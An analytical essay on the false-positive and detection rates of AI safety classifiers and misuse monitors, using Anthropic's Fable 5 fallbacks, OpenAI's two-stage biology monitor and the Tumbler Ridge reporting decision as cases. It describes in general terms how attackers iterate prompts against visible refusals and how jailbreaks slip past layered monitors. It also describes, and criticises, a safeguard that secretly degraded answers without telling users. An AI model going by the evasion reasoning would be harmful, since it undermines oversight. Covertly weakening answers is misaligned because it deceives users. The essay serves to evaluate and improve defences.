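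Anthropic illustrates the revision with a diagram in which the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moves toward the harmful end. The company did more than raise a threshold, although the diagram could be read that way. Retraining can reduce both false alarms and misses, which moving a threshold can't do. Rewriting the rules changes which requests the classifier is supposed to flag.

These changes can produce the same headline figure. In this invented example, a classifier screens 9,900 harmless biology requests and 100 harmful ones:

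| Classifier | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Fall in total fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 9,000 | 99 | |
| Same model, higher threshold | 1,280 | 80 | 85% |
| Retrained model | 1,280 | 99 | 85% |

Both options reduce fallbacks by about 85%, but the higher threshold lets through 20 harmful requests instead of one. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate from before or after the revision, so readers can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any. Its description of the final check includes the word "generally", which allows for some loss of protection.

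How much a revision reduces total fallbacks also depends on where people use the model. If biology causes 80% of the fallbacks in a chat app and 20% of those in a coding tool, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks reduces the total by 68% in the app and 17% in the tool. A programmer could therefore notice little improvement from a revision that helped students much more. Publishing each product's total fallback rate before and after the revision, along with the percentage fall, would give both groups realistic expectations.

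Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported further improvements with Fable 5.1 in September, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. The 85% figure probably describes the August revision again rather than a further cut, because the Fable 5.1 system card says that Anthropic deployed the model with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. A reader who applied the 85% cut twice would expect about 2% of the original fallbacks to remain instead of 15%.

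### Hidden safeguards and false positives

The safeguards on frontier AI development were originally hidden from users. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic planned to make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or adjusting a small part of its parameters. Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally strong safeguards.

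Researchers who found this in the 319-page system card objected. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Within two days, Anthropic apologized and switched to visible fallbacks.

In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, explained the original choice of invisible safeguards in terms of error rates. It said a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas Anthropic can target an invisible one more narrowly and get very few false positives. Making the safeguards visible would therefore mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

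The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An attacker learns from each fallback notice that the last version of a prompt failed and can keep rewriting it until the notice stops appearing, so the developer needs a wider margin to withstand repeated attempts. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer whether the classifier fired.

But an honest user can't tell either, and may build on a weakened answer without knowing that anything is wrong, which makes each false alarm more harmful. A hidden safeguard also deprives the developer of evidence. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken flags through feedback buttons and an appeal form, and uses the reports to tune its classifiers. Users couldn't have reported false positives they didn't notice, so the claim of very few false positives would have rested on Anthropic's own labels.

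### What to publish and what to withhold

The Fable 5 system card states that Anthropic prioritized its classifiers' coverage and robustness and would work on precision after launch. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says that the new cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The summary gives no numbers for these comparisons. The Fable 5.1 card has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover harmful requests, on secure and defensive coding, and on attempts to bypass the safeguards.

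Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 gives more evidence about attacks than about harmless requests. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. In an outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. The post doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't use the rule of 3 to put an upper limit on the miss rate.

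There is a reasonable case for withholding some details. Attackers might tune their prompts to a known threshold, and they could use detection rates for named attack families to choose which methods to try first.

Neither objection applies to the false positive rate. Knowing that a classifier flags 2% of questions about nursing doesn't help anyone write a prompt that evades it. Anthropic already publishes its categories of blocked and allowed requests, which probably help an attacker more. Anyone with an account can also send harmless questions and count the fallbacks, as the exam test did. But outside tests go out of date quickly, since Anthropic can change a classifier at any time. Understanding AI's question about protein, for example, got a normal answer within days. The developer, however, can measure every version on the same harmless requests and publish each rate with a date.

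Publishing detection rates needs more care. FIDO's certificates don't name the most successful attack type. A developer could similarly publish only its worst detection rate across all tested attack families, with the number of attempts, and show the details to outside evaluators. Anthropic already gives the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to its safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and new cybersecurity classifiers and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center could publish a false positive rate and a worst detection rate for each version without disclosing the threshold.

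## Misuse monitors: rare harm, human review and reports to police

When Claude Fable 5's safeguards raise a false alarm, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model. A false alarm from a misuse monitor can lead to someone losing their account or, in rare cases, to a police visit. If the monitor misses a plan for violence, human reviewers may never see it. OpenAI has described its monitors in some detail, and in 2025 it decided not to report a user who later killed eight people.

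### From topic classifier to account review

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a biology monitor for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks. The monitor runs on all of the agent's traffic:

1. A fast topic classifier decides whether a piece of content is about biology.
2. If it is, a slower reasoning model judges what kind of help the response would give, and the system blocks dangerous help.
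3. Automated systems and human experts also review conversations, ban users who are trying to create a biological threat, and may tell the police in extreme cases.

OpenAI published these results for the two automated stages:

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Anything about biology | Dangerous help within biology conversations |
| Test set | Content resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | Jailbreaks that an earlier version missed, and borderline cases, labeled by biologists |
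| Detection rate | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted the resulting false positives. That makes sense, because a false positive at this stage uses only some computing. If 2% of traffic is about biology, the published figures imply that the classifier passes on 2.6% of all traffic and has a false positive rate of 0.7%.

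The reasoning monitor's false positive rate can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the share of test examples that were dangerous. The rate would be 46% if half of them were dangerous and 11% if a fifth were. Neither figure would apply to ordinary biology homework, since OpenAI deliberately chose hard examples.

A month later, OpenAI used the same monitor for GPT-5 and repeated its figures without new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage design, extended to cybersecurity. The first stage now includes classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and content goes on to the reasoning monitor if any classifier flags it. OpenAI also measures the two stages together, on a mixture of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples.

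The Astra card also includes an outside test of the whole system by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Publishing both changes lets readers see that some of the extra protection came with more refusals for honest users.

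### What two stages do to error rates

A dangerous response gets blocked only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply:

combined detection rate = d₁ × d₂

combined false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here d₁ and f₁ are the topic classifier's rates, and d₂ and f₂ are the reasoning monitor's rates on content the topic classifier passes on. With OpenAI's figures, the combined detection rate is 0.960 × 0.838, or 80.4%. This is only an illustration, because the 96.0% is for biology in general and the 83.8% is for unusually hard examples. Dangerous requests may be easier than most to recognize as biology because they name pathogens, or harder because some users disguise them.

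The formulas are exact if the tester measures the reasoning monitor on the traffic that the topic classifier passes to it. They can give very inaccurate results if the tester measures each stage separately on all traffic and assumes that their errors are independent.

Suppose there are a million harmless messages, 20,000 of them about biology. The topic classifier sends those 20,000, or 2%, to the reasoning monitor. When the reasoning monitor is tested alone on the full million, it flags 1,000 messages, or 0.1%, all of them about biology. Multiplying 2% by 0.1% gives an estimate of 20 false alarms per million messages. The real number is 1,000, because the monitor's false positive rate on biology messages is 5%. With the topic classifier, the reasoning monitor doesn't have to run on the other 980,000 messages, but the number of false alarms stays the same.

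Independence matters much less for detection here. If OpenAI's two detection rates applied to the same set of dangerous requests, the combined rate would be between 79.8% and 83.8% however the misses overlapped.

The reverse is true of layers that can each stop an attack alone, such as the monitor and the model's own refusals. On prompts from expert testers, the ChatGPT agent model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time without any monitor. If the monitor independently missed 19.6% of the prompts that got past the model's refusals, 2.4% of all the prompts would succeed. If the same prompts tended to get past both layers, up to 12.1% could succeed. OpenAI says it trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two.

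Tests of GPT-5 give some evidence on how far the layers' errors overlap. Participants on the red-teaming platform Gray Swan submitted 277 jailbreak reports, which OpenAI sorted into six groups. OpenAI reviewed ten examples from each group and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It judged the other two harmless. If the 58 were independent trials, the monitor's miss rate on such jailbreaks would be below about 5%. If each group counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to 39%. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI replied that anyone developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned.

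That reply relies on users making many attempts. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each dangerous message, it has an 88% chance of flagging a user who sends 20. But false alarms also add up, as they do in a long agent session, so the monitor may flag a virologist who sends many harmless messages. Account reviews therefore need their own threshold, such as several flags in a week. Relying on repeated messages may not work for violence, because a user might mention a plan only once.

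### How many alerts people can read

The number of reviewers limits how low the first threshold can go. In an invented example, a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them contain real planning of serious violence. The second stage catches 90% of the real cases it receives and flags 0.2% of the harmless conversations. Each reviewer can read 40 cases a day.

| First-stage false positive rate | First-stage detection rate | Alerts per day | Real cases among them | Reviewers needed |
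|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 1,072 | 72 | 27 |
| 1% | 90% | 2,081 | 81 | 53 |
| 3% | 96% | 6,086 | 86 | 153 |

A team of 60 can read 2,400 cases a day, so the first-stage false positive rate has to stay near 1%. The table probably overstates the work at 3%, because the extra conversations flagged at a lower threshold are less suspicious, and the second stage should flag a smaller share of them.

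The company also chose to have 60 reviewers. Moving to the 3% threshold takes 100 more reviewers and finds about five more real cases a day. If a reviewer costs $400 a day, each extra case costs about $7,400, which seems cheap for a chance to prevent a killing. A company that says its threshold is as low as its staff can handle should also explain how it chose the number of staff.

The number of alerts also varies from day to day. If it rises to 3,000 a day and the team still reads 2,400, then after ten days 6,000 cases are waiting, or two and a half days' work. That delay is too long for an imminent threat, so reviewers would sensibly read the highest-scoring cases first. But then they may never reach the lowest-scoring ones, which would raise the effective threshold without anyone deciding to.

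### Misses that nobody reviews

The team in this example finds 81 real cases a day at the 1% threshold. If it reads only flagged conversations, it can't tell whether the monitor missed 19 others or 19,000.

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would give an estimate. If there are N unflagged conversations and reviewers find k real cases in a random sample of n, the estimated number of misses is N × k/n. By the rule of 30, a reasonably precise estimate requires a sample with about 30 misses. For a monitor that misses 19% of real cases, that means reading this many conversations:

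| Share of conversations that are harmful | Unflagged conversations to read | Time for 60 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 160,000 | About two months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16 million | About 18 years |
| 1 in a million | 160 million | About 180 years |

Random sampling can therefore measure misses for common offenses such as spam, but not for planned attacks. A small sample can still reveal very large failures. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing, the rule of 3 puts misses below 0.1% of unflagged conversations. In this example, that allows up to 100,000 misses a day, so the monitor could be catching less than a thousandth of the real cases.

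The operator can improve on this by sampling unevenly. It could read one in ten of the conversations just below the threshold and one in 100,000 of the others, then count each real case as ten or 100,000, depending on its group. This works well if most misses score just below the threshold, but if they score near zero, as the injections that Prompt Guard 2 missed did, the sample will almost never include one.

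An operator can also run test cases through its monitor. OpenAI ran two days of its biology testers' traffic through its enforcement process. The process sent every active tester to human review, and staff banned them all. But these testers were asking for dangerous material as part of their job, and someone who asks one careful question a week would be harder to find.

Sampling also intrudes on privacy, since staff have to read the conversations of people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. Staff would read fewer of these conversations if a model read the sample first and passed on only what it flagged, but they would then not see any case the model missed.

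### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for a suspected violation of the company's rules on violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then considered both whether the account broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its standard for a report to police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also says that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a report and decided against it.

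On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), a police spokesman confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

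O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria some months before the letter. Reviewers can now report a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the standard sounds much the same as before, but reviewers now need less evidence to meet it.

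Who made the decision in 2025 is disputed. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that company leaders refused. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has declined to give the province the conversations, and nobody has published them. The company is also asking a court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the rule was bad or reviewers misapplied a reasonable one.

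### The classifier's threshold and the rule for reports

The monitor flagged the first account and people read the case, so a lower classifier threshold would have made no difference. The decision not to call the police depended on the rule for reporting cases. In the letter, OpenAI also promised to reassess its automated thresholds for violence periodically, which could help with other users.

That rule is also a threshold, although people apply it to their own judgment of the risk. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of the account owners are planning attacks. A strict rule might report 100 accounts, including one of the two. A looser rule might report 2,000 and include both. The looser rule finds one more attacker and sends the police 1,899 more reports about people who weren't going to attack anyone.

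OpenAI's statement that it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account is like a detection rate measured on a single known case. It doesn't show how many other accounts the new criteria cover. O'Leary promised transparency about reports to the police. The most useful figures would be how many accounts people reviewed, how many they reported, and how often the police found a real threat.

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit, on public safety grounds, that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". A call might not have been enough, because the police might not have had grounds to act eight months earlier. But they could have compared the report with whatever else they knew about the user, which OpenAI's staff could not do.

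O'Leary argues for restraint to protect the privacy of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. Some people who write about violence are working on a novel, and others are angry or ill. A police visit can be frightening or dangerous for them, and people who fear being reported may stop talking about violent thoughts to anyone, including a chatbot that might have calmed them. Too many reports could also harm public safety, because the police would have to find the two real threats among 2,000 reports.

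The harm from a false report depends on how the police respond. Checking existing records harms far fewer people than sending armed officers to the door. OpenAI has promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, and the two could agree on a mild first response to weaker warnings. That would justify a looser reporting rule, just as Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model justifies a lower threshold.

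Chatbot companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026), so each writes its own rule. Under a separate policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) releases user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. But the police can't request data on a user they don't know about.

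### What human review can repair

Human review can remove most false alarms. In the staffing example, reviewers see 81 real cases and 2,000 false alarms a day. If they correctly recognize 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they confirm 73 real cases and 20 false ones a day. The share of accusations that are correct rises from 4% to 78%, but there are still 7,300 false accusations a year.

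Human reviewers can't recover a case that the monitor never flagged. They also miss some that it did flag, eight a day in this example. Review is a third stage, so the overall detection rate is the product of all three stages' rates.

The UK police also have an officer check the candidates from each face search, and inspectors found that some investigators trusted the software too much. Reviewers of a misuse monitor may be more likely to trust it too little, because they can get used to dismissing alerts when 96% of them are false.

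An officer can also check the result of a face search by comparing the two photographs and finding out where the suspect was. OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations, and they had to predict what the user would do. The police could have looked for other evidence, but only if OpenAI had first given them the user's name, and its rule was meant to limit such disclosures.

OpenAI's system cards give error rates for the software but not for the human reviewers. A company could measure the reviewers' error rates by adding old cases with known outcomes to their queue unannounced, and publish the share they escalate. The test would be limited because there are few such cases, and most reviewers would now recognize the one from Tumbler Ridge.
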